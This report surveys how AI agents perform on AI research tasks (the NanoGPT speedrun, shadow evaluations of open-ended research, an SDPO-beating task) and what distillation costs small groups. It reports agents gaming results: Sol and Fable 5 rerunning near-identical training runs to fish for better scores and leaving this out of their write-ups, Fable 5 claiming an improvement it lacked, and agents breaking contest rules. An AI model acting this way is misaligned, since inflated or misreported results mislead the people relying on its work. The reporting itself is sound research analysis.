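| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' actual improvements are the same in every row. Opus 4.8 improved on its starting point by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the two models' ideas were good enough to accept, but these accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training data, and rejected a trick by Opus 4.8 that stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target. They described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

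Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a small group's GPU bill may matter more than the price of the model. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, because the agents had constant access to 32 GPUs and used them freely, whereas human contestants mostly tried things out on one. A cheaper set-up would hardly change the horizon, though. An agent whose improvements stop at about 1.3% will meet the human line near $3,300 whether it spent $300 or $3,000 to reach that improvement. That difference would matter a great deal to the group paying for it, so the horizon is a better measure of an agent's ability than of its value for money.

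### Why agents do well at first and then stall

METR uses what it calls the apple-picking model to explain why running an agent ten times may add little, even if $1,000 spent on the agent achieves more than $1,000 spent on a person. In this model, possible improvements are apples at different heights on a tree. People can reach all of them, but slowly. An agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the others, so a second agent of the same kind has none left to pick.

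As a simple example with invented numbers, suppose the easy improvements are worth 1.3% in total, and every $500 spent on the agent finds 63% of those that remain. Human work costs $2,500 for each 1% improvement, as in METR's estimate.

| Budget | Gain from the agent | Gain from people |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| $3,250 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| $10,000 | 1.3% | 4.0% |

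The expenditure horizon here is about $3,250, but a sensible group would stop the agent after about $940, when the next dollar would achieve more if spent on human labour. By then the agent has made an improvement of 1.1%, which would have cost $2,750 in human labour, so the group has saved about $1,800. METR calls this the cost saving. The group gets it only once per problem, until a stronger model arrives that can make harder improvements.

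The model also predicts that an agent's results depend on how much work other agents have already done on the problem, not on how much people have done. If so, a small group should use its agent on code that no agent has worked on. This may partly explain why Suwannik's agent reported improvements on all eleven of the papers it tried, while METR's agents struggled to get past 1.5% on a record that already included agents' work.

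The evidence fits the model fairly well. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, the company Intology found that coding agents recovered only 9.3% of the progress people had made, and used most of their computing on tuning. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) studies how the changes in Karpathy's loop become less varied over time. In the first 60 or so rounds, the agent still tried different kinds of change, from optimiser settings to the length of the training texts. But the plateau in the invented table is too flat. In METR's runs, the newest models gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of the budget, into the thousands of dollars, so the returns on each extra dollar fell steeply but the agents kept making progress.

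Easy improvements can still be valuable, especially in GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chip. A kernel is quick to time and easy to check. In January 2026, researchers used TTT-Discover, a method that continues training a model while it works on a single problem, to speed up a kernel used in the protein-structure model AlphaFold. The result beat the best human versions by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task thought its strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed. In June, the company Recursive announced similar results in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). Its system closed 18% of the gap between the previous best score and the estimated optimum on 235 kernel-writing tasks, according to a conference slide published by AI Engineer (2026).

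The same system cut the speedrun record by 2.8%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. At METR's rate, people would have charged about $6,900 for that improvement, so the system saved money only if Recursive spent less.

### Runs with newer models

Prime Intellect has run the largest public tests, on a different track of the speedrun. On this track, contestants may change only the optimiser (the method that updates the parameters during training) and related settings, and the winner is whoever needs the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did about 10,000 runs over two weeks. These used about 14,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost about $42,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

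The agents had help, however. They could read other contestants' public submissions, and the best results relied on those submissions. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, often to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or was stuck on one method. Claude kept stopping to ask for directions, although its instructions told it not to. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

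In August, Prime Intellect tested 18 models in 153 runs with no internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the best human claim at the time was 2,600. These are some of the best results:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap closed | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
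| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%. This can't be compared with the 1% to 1.5% that METR found for older models, because METR's agents started from a record that people had been improving for nearly two years, while Prime Intellect's started from a baseline with known improvements still to find. It is better to compare models within the table. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so Fable 5's early lead over Opus 5 could be due to chance, but its lead over Opus 4.8 is too large for that. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs for each model and continued the most promising one, so the results show strong runs rather than typical ones.

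Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, but they differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or mistook their own bugs for evidence against it. Stronger ones reran experiments with borderline results, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version. A better model therefore gets more out of the same GPUs. The choice of model seems to matter a lot in this kind of research, although developers got work merged at almost the same rate after they lost access to Fable 5 in June.

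Fable 5's run used eight H200 GPUs for 8.7 days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. At the same assumed price, the GPU time would cost about $5,000, plus model fees. Many university labs could afford one such run, but few could afford 153 runs.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) had a similar result. Its loop applied known techniques to improve three public training recipes, without human help during the search. Meanwhile, human contestants on Prime Intellect's track lowered the best claimed result from 2,990 steps in May to 2,600 in August, although some of them were probably using agents too. GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could copy from the contestants, and only 3,234 in August, when it couldn't. The August run was much shorter, so lack of access to other people's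 ideas explains only part of the difference.

### Whether the gains carry over to large models

An improvement to a GPT-2-sized model with 124 million parameters is useful mainly if it also works on larger models. The best example of one that does is Muon, an optimiser that a contestant introduced in the speedrun's third record, in October 2024. It cut the training time by 21%. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the model in the contest. So an outsider with a few GPUs can change how companies train frontier-scale models.

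But Muon was a human invention, and METR classes it as a breakthrough. METR cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the largest efficiency gains have come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. It therefore expects that an idea like Muon can transfer, while tricks that only help small models probably won't. Much of what agents find looks like such tricks. Training schedules tuned to reach a loss of exactly 3.28 have no obvious use elsewhere, and the maintainer thought the agents' changes would be less useful for other models. Prime Intellect also isn't strongly convinced that methods from its track would scale.

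Some evidence suggests that improvements found on small models can carry over to larger ones. The 20 or so changes from Karpathy's two-day run were found on a 12-layer model and also helped a 24-layer one. The nanochat leaderboard now accepts an improvement only if it is likely to work across models of different depths. Doubling the number of layers is a modest test compared with the jump from the speedrun to Kimi K2, but a small group can afford it.

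Larger tests soon require too much computing for a small group. If the training data grows in step with the model, a model with ten times as many parameters takes about a hundred times as much computing to train, so a five-minute experiment would take more than eight hours on the same GPU. The group can still check its best three or four ideas at that size, but repeating a night's 100 experiments would take 35 days. At a hundred times the original size, a single run would take 35 days. Agents can find promising ideas on small models with little computing, but the group still needs someone to decide which few to test on larger ones.

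## Open-ended research: whether agents supply ideas and judgement

Choosing a research question takes judgement, and so does deciding which few ideas deserve a larger test. If agents supply only labour, a small group still depends on the one or two people who know which experiments are worth running, and a group without such people would just produce weak research faster. If agents could also supply judgement, two recent graduates could in effect hire a senior researcher as well as assistants, and neither headcount nor expertise would limit what they attempted.

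The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Two years later, agents can do the engineering for a whole research project, but they have been much worse at supplying ideas and judgement.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

The most informative test comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They give an agent the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask that paper's authors to review what the agent writes as if it were a conference submission. They call this method shadow evaluation. The agent can't have seen the answer in training or find it online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

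They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The first, which had authors at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models can take on and how to control them. The second, from a group that included University of Toronto researchers, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble what such a model can handle.

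Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in an open-source agent framework called OpenClaw. The agent had $3,000 of API credits, further credits for GPUs, full web access, and five days. It could start helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The humans gave it no research advice, but they fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a rewrite because the papers were very hard to read.

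The engineering went well, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of GPU-hours. One agent worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. The reviewers thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to the ones the reviewers themselves had started with.

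They still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both projects went wrong in the first hours. The agent working on personas had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but it got some positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, after weak tests that relied on artificial changes to the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called "a huge leap". Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

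In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. But it listed the fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but less interesting. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether AI can already judge research and only needs to act on its own verdicts, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

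They repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier result. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing one at scale. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, but it made no new contribution either.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) used only two questions in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to compare them with. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon run away. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because AI reviewers with no stake in the question made the same criticisms. A more serious problem is that the agents had to produce a paper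 and had no option to report failure, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. The original authors also had months and far more GPU time, but an agent that leaves half its budget unused would probably not have done much with more.

### Inventing a training method

These agents may have failed partly because they had no clear target. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that gave agents one. They had to invent a way of training a language model that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong, recent, human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Like the speedrun, the task had a score, but doing well on it was meant to require a new idea.

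| Model | Had it seen SDPO? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | No improvement, although it claimed one |
| GPT-6 Astra | Very probably, in training | The highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO, but still below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Very probably, in training | Tried to build SDPO, gave up after several bad results |

Sol's figure is 15% when the methods have the same training time. A more generous reading gives 35%, but that ignores how much slower Sol's method made training. Even the 15% seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and it still fell short of the published result. So these agents lacked the idea and also had trouble getting a known idea to work, which is surprising given how well agents handle the engineering elsewhere.

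Both Sol and Fable 5 also exaggerated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew what this would do. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left its own out. The agents in the shadow evaluation behaved much better. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught results that helper agents had invented or misreported. One possible reason is that they had no score that luck could raise. If so, a small group that turns its research question into a score will get faster feedback but will also have to check the results more carefully.

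These tests quickly became dated. Kirgis and colleagues had no access to Fable 5's full abilities because Anthropic limits what the model does in frontier AI research. Epoch AI couldn't test Astra's inventiveness on a method the model already knew. Kirgis and colleagues also cited a board game at which models had failed to improve with practice. Since Astra's release, Epoch AI has found that frontier models play that game better than the median human, though this doesn't show that they learn from experience.

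Other results from late 2026 are mixed. Epoch, a fairly small research organisation, gave models a set of its own regular tasks, from graphic design to planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and Astra scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that judgement may not lag for long. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Five models also fell short of the target on a new set of 25 machine-learning research challenges, which give agents 12 hours to design their own experiments and choose their own measures of success (Radar Digital, 2026,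 *FrontierML*).

### Innovation or imitation

An agent might fail to write a good paper and still have good ideas. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the novelty of agents' ideas. They chose six tasks, such as classifying images of birds and forecasting weather data, and collected 327 entries for methods people had published for those tasks. They broke each method into modules and recorded which option it used for each. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. If an agent's method matches a published one except in how it combines several predictions, the distance is 1.

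Six agents each attempted every task twice, once with a folder of the published papers and code and once without. Each of the 72 attempts had up to 24 hours on one GPU, which is well within a small group's means. Ten attempts matched or beat the best human result, eight of them on the same task, recognising emotions in text. Of all the methods the agents produced, 45.3% had the same design as a published one and another 28.4% differed from the nearest published one in a single module. Only 3.2% didn't fit this classification, and none of those were in the top quarter for their task.

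Yang and colleagues conclude that agents mostly reuse and recombine what people have already done. That is probably true, but their numbers may understate how original agents are. They built the scheme from the human methods, so every human method fits it automatically. A fair comparison would leave out each human paper in turn and measure its distance from the others, and I suspect many would also score 0 or 1. A new option for an existing module also counts as inside the scheme. Muon, the optimiser that spread from the speedrun to a trillion-parameter model, would probably count as changing just one module.

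The agents' search behavior is better evidence that they lack a researcher's habits. Each attempt allowed up to ten solutions, but the median attempt covered only 3.5 different designs. Five of the six agents could search the web, yet they looked for existing methods for the task in only 2 of 60 attempts. When they had the folder of papers, they opened 5.4% of it.

Agents seem to try bolder ideas as models improve, at least when they have a score to work towards. In the image-classifier contest described in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the existing solution, whereas Fable 5 introduced new ideas.

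### What acceptance by reviewers shows

The best-known claims that AI can do research by itself rest on peer review, and many come from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Its first AI Scientist, in 2024, proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote papers, but Sakana didn't submit any. In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers written by the second version to a workshop at the ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. In 2026 *Nature* published the company's account of this work, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. The journal endorsed an article about the system, which doesn't mean that the system writes papers fit for *Nature*.

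Acceptance of an AI-written paper shows that a few people who knew the field read it and found it plausible, so the experiments must have run and the text must have made sense. The agents in the shadow evaluation did not meet even this standard, since both their papers exceeded the page limit and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

But reviewers at AI conferences are overworked and often disagree. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. This matters more for AI-written papers because they cost so little to produce. Suppose each one has a 10% chance of acceptance. Someone who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9²⁰), and can announce it without mentioning the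 rest. To judge the system, we need to know how many papers it wrote, how many its makers submitted, and how much people helped. Intology, for example, reported that a paper from its system Zochi got into the main ACL conference in 2025, but humans had helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Sakana's newest system does better on the first two counts. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, October 2026) reports that they submitted a single paper made with an early version, and that ALIFE, a conference on artificial life, accepted it. The paper was about a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. The system automated only parts of the research, and people then edited and checked the paper, to an extent that Lange and colleagues describe as limited. We can't tell from this how much of the paper's quality came from the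 people.

The system can take on a loosely worded question, but it converts the question into a scored problem before the search begins. A researcher writes a short brief, and agents turn it into an experimental design and a program that scores each attempt. Several agents then search in parallel. In each cycle, one agent writes down a hypothesis and the criteria for testing it, and another runs the test, which makes it harder to change the hypothesis afterwards to fit the results. Other agents then remove parts of the winning program one at a time to see which matter, and the last agents write the paper and check its claims against the data.

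Lange and colleagues say that fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius", and offer their system partly as a remedy. When they ran it without human direction, its output included an optimisation algorithm that matched or beat CMA-ES, the classical tuning method, on five of seven control tasks it hadn't been trained on. The algorithm is now in a public software library, though the library is Lange's own.

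### Why mathematics has gone faster

In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, and not all of that work can reasonably be called imitation. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Shortly afterwards, as MTS Live's *8/3* reported in August, OpenAI announced ten major results in mathematics and computer science that had cost about $2,000 in tokens, less than the API budget for one of the rejected papers. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also credits a later model with helping to solve long-open problems. If models can find ideas that mathematicians missed for decades, why can't they write an acceptable machine-learning paper?

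One reason is that someone else had already done the work the agents are bad at. Erdős chose the question, and mathematicians had long agreed that it was worth answering. Once a model proposes a proof, other people or a computer can check it, and a wrong one is easy to discard. The agent studying personas had to decide which traits to test, how much data was enough, and whether anyone would care about the result. It made these decisions badly, and no program could check them.

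Models are also easier to train on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to become clear, as with the choice of a research direction. Kirgis and colleagues think an AI reviewer that could reliably judge research would allow quick progress here too. How long the present weakness lasts may depend on whether anyone can build such a reviewer.

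The agents failed Epoch's task even though it had a score, so the contrast between checkable and open-ended problems doesn't explain everything. A score from a training run is much less useful than a proof checker. If one run takes 30 GPU-hours (an invented figure), 3,000 GPU-hours allow 100 runs, which is enough to test only about 12 ideas if each needs eight runs to rule out luck. An agent that can test only 12 ideas has to choose them well, whereas one working on a proof can throw away thousands of bad attempts. A small group has the same problem, and having less computing power makes it worse.

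Some AI research is closer to mathematics because its results can be checked. Agents should do well at proving theorems and writing faster kernels, since they can have a proof verified or a kernel timed. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect fast progress on efficiency, but doubt that it will spread to AI research as a whole. They also admit that nobody knows how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research.

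### What a few experts add

For now, the tests suggest that agents need help at only a few points in a project, but that the project's success depends on that help. An experienced researcher who checked the personas project after five hours could have told the agent to try the other two methods. Someone who read the AI reviews a few days later could have picked out the two or three objections that mattered. Each task would have taken about an hour at most, and the agent could have done nearly all the work in between.

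Nobody has properly tested whether expert advice improves agents' open-ended research. The ALIFE paper is one success with no comparison, and the hundred or so interventions during Prime Intellect's first speedrun were partly to keep the agents within the rules. A good experiment would repeat the shadow evaluation with two agents on each question and have an expert who hasn't seen the answer advise one of them for half an hour a day. If the advised agent's paper were good enough to accept, a small team with one strong researcher could get much more done than its size suggests.

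That researcher's time would then limit how many good projects the group can run. If each project needs five hours of the researcher's attention a week and the researcher has twenty, the group can run four, however many agents it rents. This is still a large gain for a group that could previously staff only one. It is also consistent with the pessimistic case in the newsletter Import AI, in which AI keeps getting better at engineering but not at research, and firms still become faster and need less labour.

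A team with no experienced researcher gains much less. It can rent the same agents and get AI reviews of its drafts cheaply. Two of the three outside reviewing tools in the shadow evaluation were free, and the third cost $60. But the tools disagreed, and both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which recommended accepting early drafts. A team of beginners could easily make the same mistake.

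## Data generation: training a model on a stronger model's outputs

Small groups often lack both experienced researchers and training data, and they can buy the data, though not the researchers, through an API. In a method called distillation, a group puts thousands of questions to a strong model and trains a smaller model on the answers. The most detailed figures come from large companies, so they are more useful for understanding the method than for estimating what a university lab can afford.

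### From prompts to a trained model

Suppose a team of three wants a model with 7 billion parameters that is good at maths. It would work in four steps:

1. The team collects problems that are varied, fairly hard and have known answers.
2. It sends each problem to the stronger model, the teacher, several times and saves the worked solutions.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one and throws away the wrong solutions. For coding problems, it runs tests instead.
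4. The team fine-tunes the smaller model, the student, on the solutions that remain.

In the last step, the student receives a problem x and the teacher's solution as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. Training changes the student's parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The student gradually becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

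In its original, stricter sense from 2015, distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "so" 60% and "therefore" 30%, the student learns both probabilities, not just the word the teacher produced. APIs don't expose the information this requires, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so outsiders have to train on the text.

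Filtering can make the training data better than the teacher's average answer. A teacher that solves a hard problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries (1 − 0.7⁸), and the student is trained only on the successes. The team still pays for all eight tries, and a program that checks only final answers will keep a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning.

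### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and several smaller models distilled from it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program rewarded the correct ones. Over 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers, some tens of thousands of tokens long. Its score on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

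*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 generate candidate answers, kept the best and added some data on other subjects, for a total of about 800,000 samples. DeepSeek then fine-tuned existing open-weight models on these samples, without putting them through R1's own training process. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reports that this worked better than its attempts to train small models directly by reinforcement learning.

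Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores of the students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
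| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the parameters a model uses to process a given token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student is much smaller than its teacher.

The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but only about a third of its score on AIME. One likely reason is that errors add up over a long solution. Suppose, for illustration, that the teacher gets each step right 99.5% of the time and the student 97.5%. The teacher would then solve 95% of ten-step problems and the student 78%. On fifty-step problems, the teacher would solve 78% and the student 28%. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, but small differences in reliability still matter more on harder problems.

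GPQA scores probably also reflect how little a small model knows. Guessing would score about 25% on this test, which has four options per question. The smallest student scores 9 points above that, and R1 scores 46 points above it. Training on worked solutions can teach a model to reason in small steps, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters can't store much knowledge of chemistry.

Epoch AI's notes describe these student models as trained with the strict method, on R1's probabilities. That seems to be a mistake, since the published model cards describe ordinary fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples. The difference matters to small groups because anyone who can collect a teacher's full answers can fine-tune a model on them.

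### What the data costs

Epoch AI estimates that R1's samples are around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens for a strong hosted model, generating them would cost $100,000. If the group keeps only one answer in four, it would pay $400,000 for the same number of samples. With a cheaper teacher at an assumed $2 per million tokens, the costs would be $8,000 and $32,000.

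Training the student costs much less. It takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass through 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 530 hours, which costs about $1,600 at $3 an hour. Long solutions make the actual cost somewhat higher, and a group would probably make more than one pass. Even so, if the teacher is expensive, nearly all the money would go toward its answers. A small group therefore needs to know how few examples are enough.

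### From copying style to copying reasoning

The first cheap imitations appeared in 2023. Stanford researchers made Alpaca for less than $600 by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Its answers looked a lot like those of a much better model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested models of this kind and found that imitation improved their style and their ability to follow instructions, but not their factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble seeing the difference. The paper concluded that companies with strong base models (models before fine-tuning) had a lasting advantage.

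Models trained on R1's outputs do solve problems, and style doesn't affect their scores when a program checks only the final number. One change was the data. A short answer gives the student model a conclusion it may have no way of reaching, so it learns to produce confident conclusions. A worked solution breaks the problem into steps that a small model can mostly manage, including steps where the teacher model identifies an error and tries another approach.

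But the base models had also improved much since 2023, and this may explain as much as the data does. If Qwen2.5 had already learned most of the necessary mathematics in its original training, the worked solutions only had to teach it to reason at length with that knowledge. In that case, the conclusion from 2023 still holds, except that small groups can now download the strong base model for free.

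### What small groups have built

The best evidence for this explanation comes from a small academic project, *s1* (2025). Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues selected 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They collected worked solutions from a Google Gemini model and fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on them. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $20 at the same assumed price. At 5,000 tokens each, the 1,000 solutions would cost about $125 from a teacher model priced at $25 per million tokens.

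The model's AIME score rose from 27% to 50%. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop made it reason for longer and raised the score to 57%. Without the added "Wait", training on all 59,000 problems gave 53%, and training on a random 1,000 gave 37%. The test has only 30 questions, so 50% and 53% differ by one question, but choosing the examples well seems to have mattered more than having many.

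DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 72.6% after training on 800 times as many examples. The teachers differed, so this is a loose comparison, but it suggests that the first thousand examples added as much as the next several hundred thousand. That would greatly help a group with a budget of $500, although the $500 doesn't include the cost of training Qwen2.5, which Alibaba paid.

A few weeks earlier, a team at Berkeley had similarly trained its model, Sky-T1, on 17,000 examples written by an open-weight model. The training cost about $450. OpenThoughts, a larger collaboration of universities and start-ups, then ran more than a thousand experiments on how to build such datasets. It found that the stronger of two models can be the worse teacher. Lambert likewise writes that outputs from some teachers unexpectedly make the student worse, and calls distillation "fundamentally a research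 problem". Finding a good method can therefore cost much more than using one, but OpenThoughts published its data, so later groups can build on it.

Olmo 3 shows what the method requires at a larger scale. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit larger than the groups this report covers, trained the model from scratch and included the OpenThoughts data in its recipe. Its fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, five times as many as R1's. To produce synthetic data, the team used millions of GPU-hours on a US government supercomputer, along with donated cloud credits. Lambert says the institute didn't have that many GPUs of its own, or the cash for them. Distillation lets such an organisation use research credits almost like extra compute, without buying a cluster.

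All these projects produced useful models well below the frontier of their time, mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. A small group could distil a decent assistant for its narrow subject if it can write a few thousand good prompts. These projects do not show that such a group can copy a frontier model's general ability.

### Graders, practice tasks and environments

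The student doesn't have to copy the teacher's answers. In reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts, and a frontier model can supply most of what surrounds them:

- It can grade attempts that no program can check. The group writes a list of criteria, and the grader's score becomes the student's reward. The risk is that the student learns to please the grader, and DeepSeek avoided model-based graders on reasoning problems for this reason.
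- It can write practice tasks, for example by taking working software, adding a bug, and writing tests that fail until someone removes it.
- It can build whole environments, which are simulated workplaces with files, tools and a way to tell whether the job is done. Coding agents need thousands of these to practise in.

According to Lambert, most distillation is processing and refining existing data, which uses many tokens to produce a few good ones.

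The best evidence of how developers combine these uses comes from accounts that Anthropic banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu used Claude to judge its models' outputs, filter training data and write tasks with solutions and tests. In most of the exchanges that Anthropic traced to Zhipu over ten days in June, Zhipu used Claude to clean up answers it had already collected. Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct developers' working environments from records of their coding sessions. SenseTime used Claude to write the code for distillation and to run the training.

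A small group could use a model for any of these jobs, saving expert labour that the group would struggle to pay for. With a good grader or a good set of tasks, the student can also improve beyond what its teacher would have written. But the student has to generate its own attempts, which a teacher's answers can't replace, and Lambert notes that this takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning. So a team with eight GPUs may soon have more practice tasks than it can use.

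### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI estimates that distillation can let a developer match a set of broad capabilities with several times less compute, but it calls the evidence patchy.

Models distilled from R1 needed several times less pretraining compute than models that reached the same score on GPQA without distillation, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Epoch AI thinks such estimates depend too much on the choice of test, so it looks for models that do well across many tests. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so the factor of six is at most an upper limit on how much distillation helped.

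The other evidence comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, which seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But crowd workers also had trouble telling the 2023 imitations from the original, so a close vote may mainly show that the small model writes like the large one. OpenAI can also train its small models on the large models' full output probabilities and hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't get. And a model with fewer parameters costs less to run but doesn't necessarily cost less to train.

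Epoch AI adds four caveats of its own:

- Abilities are harder to transfer as the student gets smaller. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept the same broad range of abilities.
- Distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. The mini models, for instance, are often weaker at recalling facts.
- Labs can keep their best models to themselves or to selected customers.
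- Good reasoning across many kinds of task still seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning.

Recent training recipes support the last caveat. According to Interconnects, the developers of MAI-Thinking-1 trained three specialist models by reinforcement learning, distilled their solutions into a single model, and then did another round of reinforcement learning. Distillation replaced neither reinforcement learning stage.

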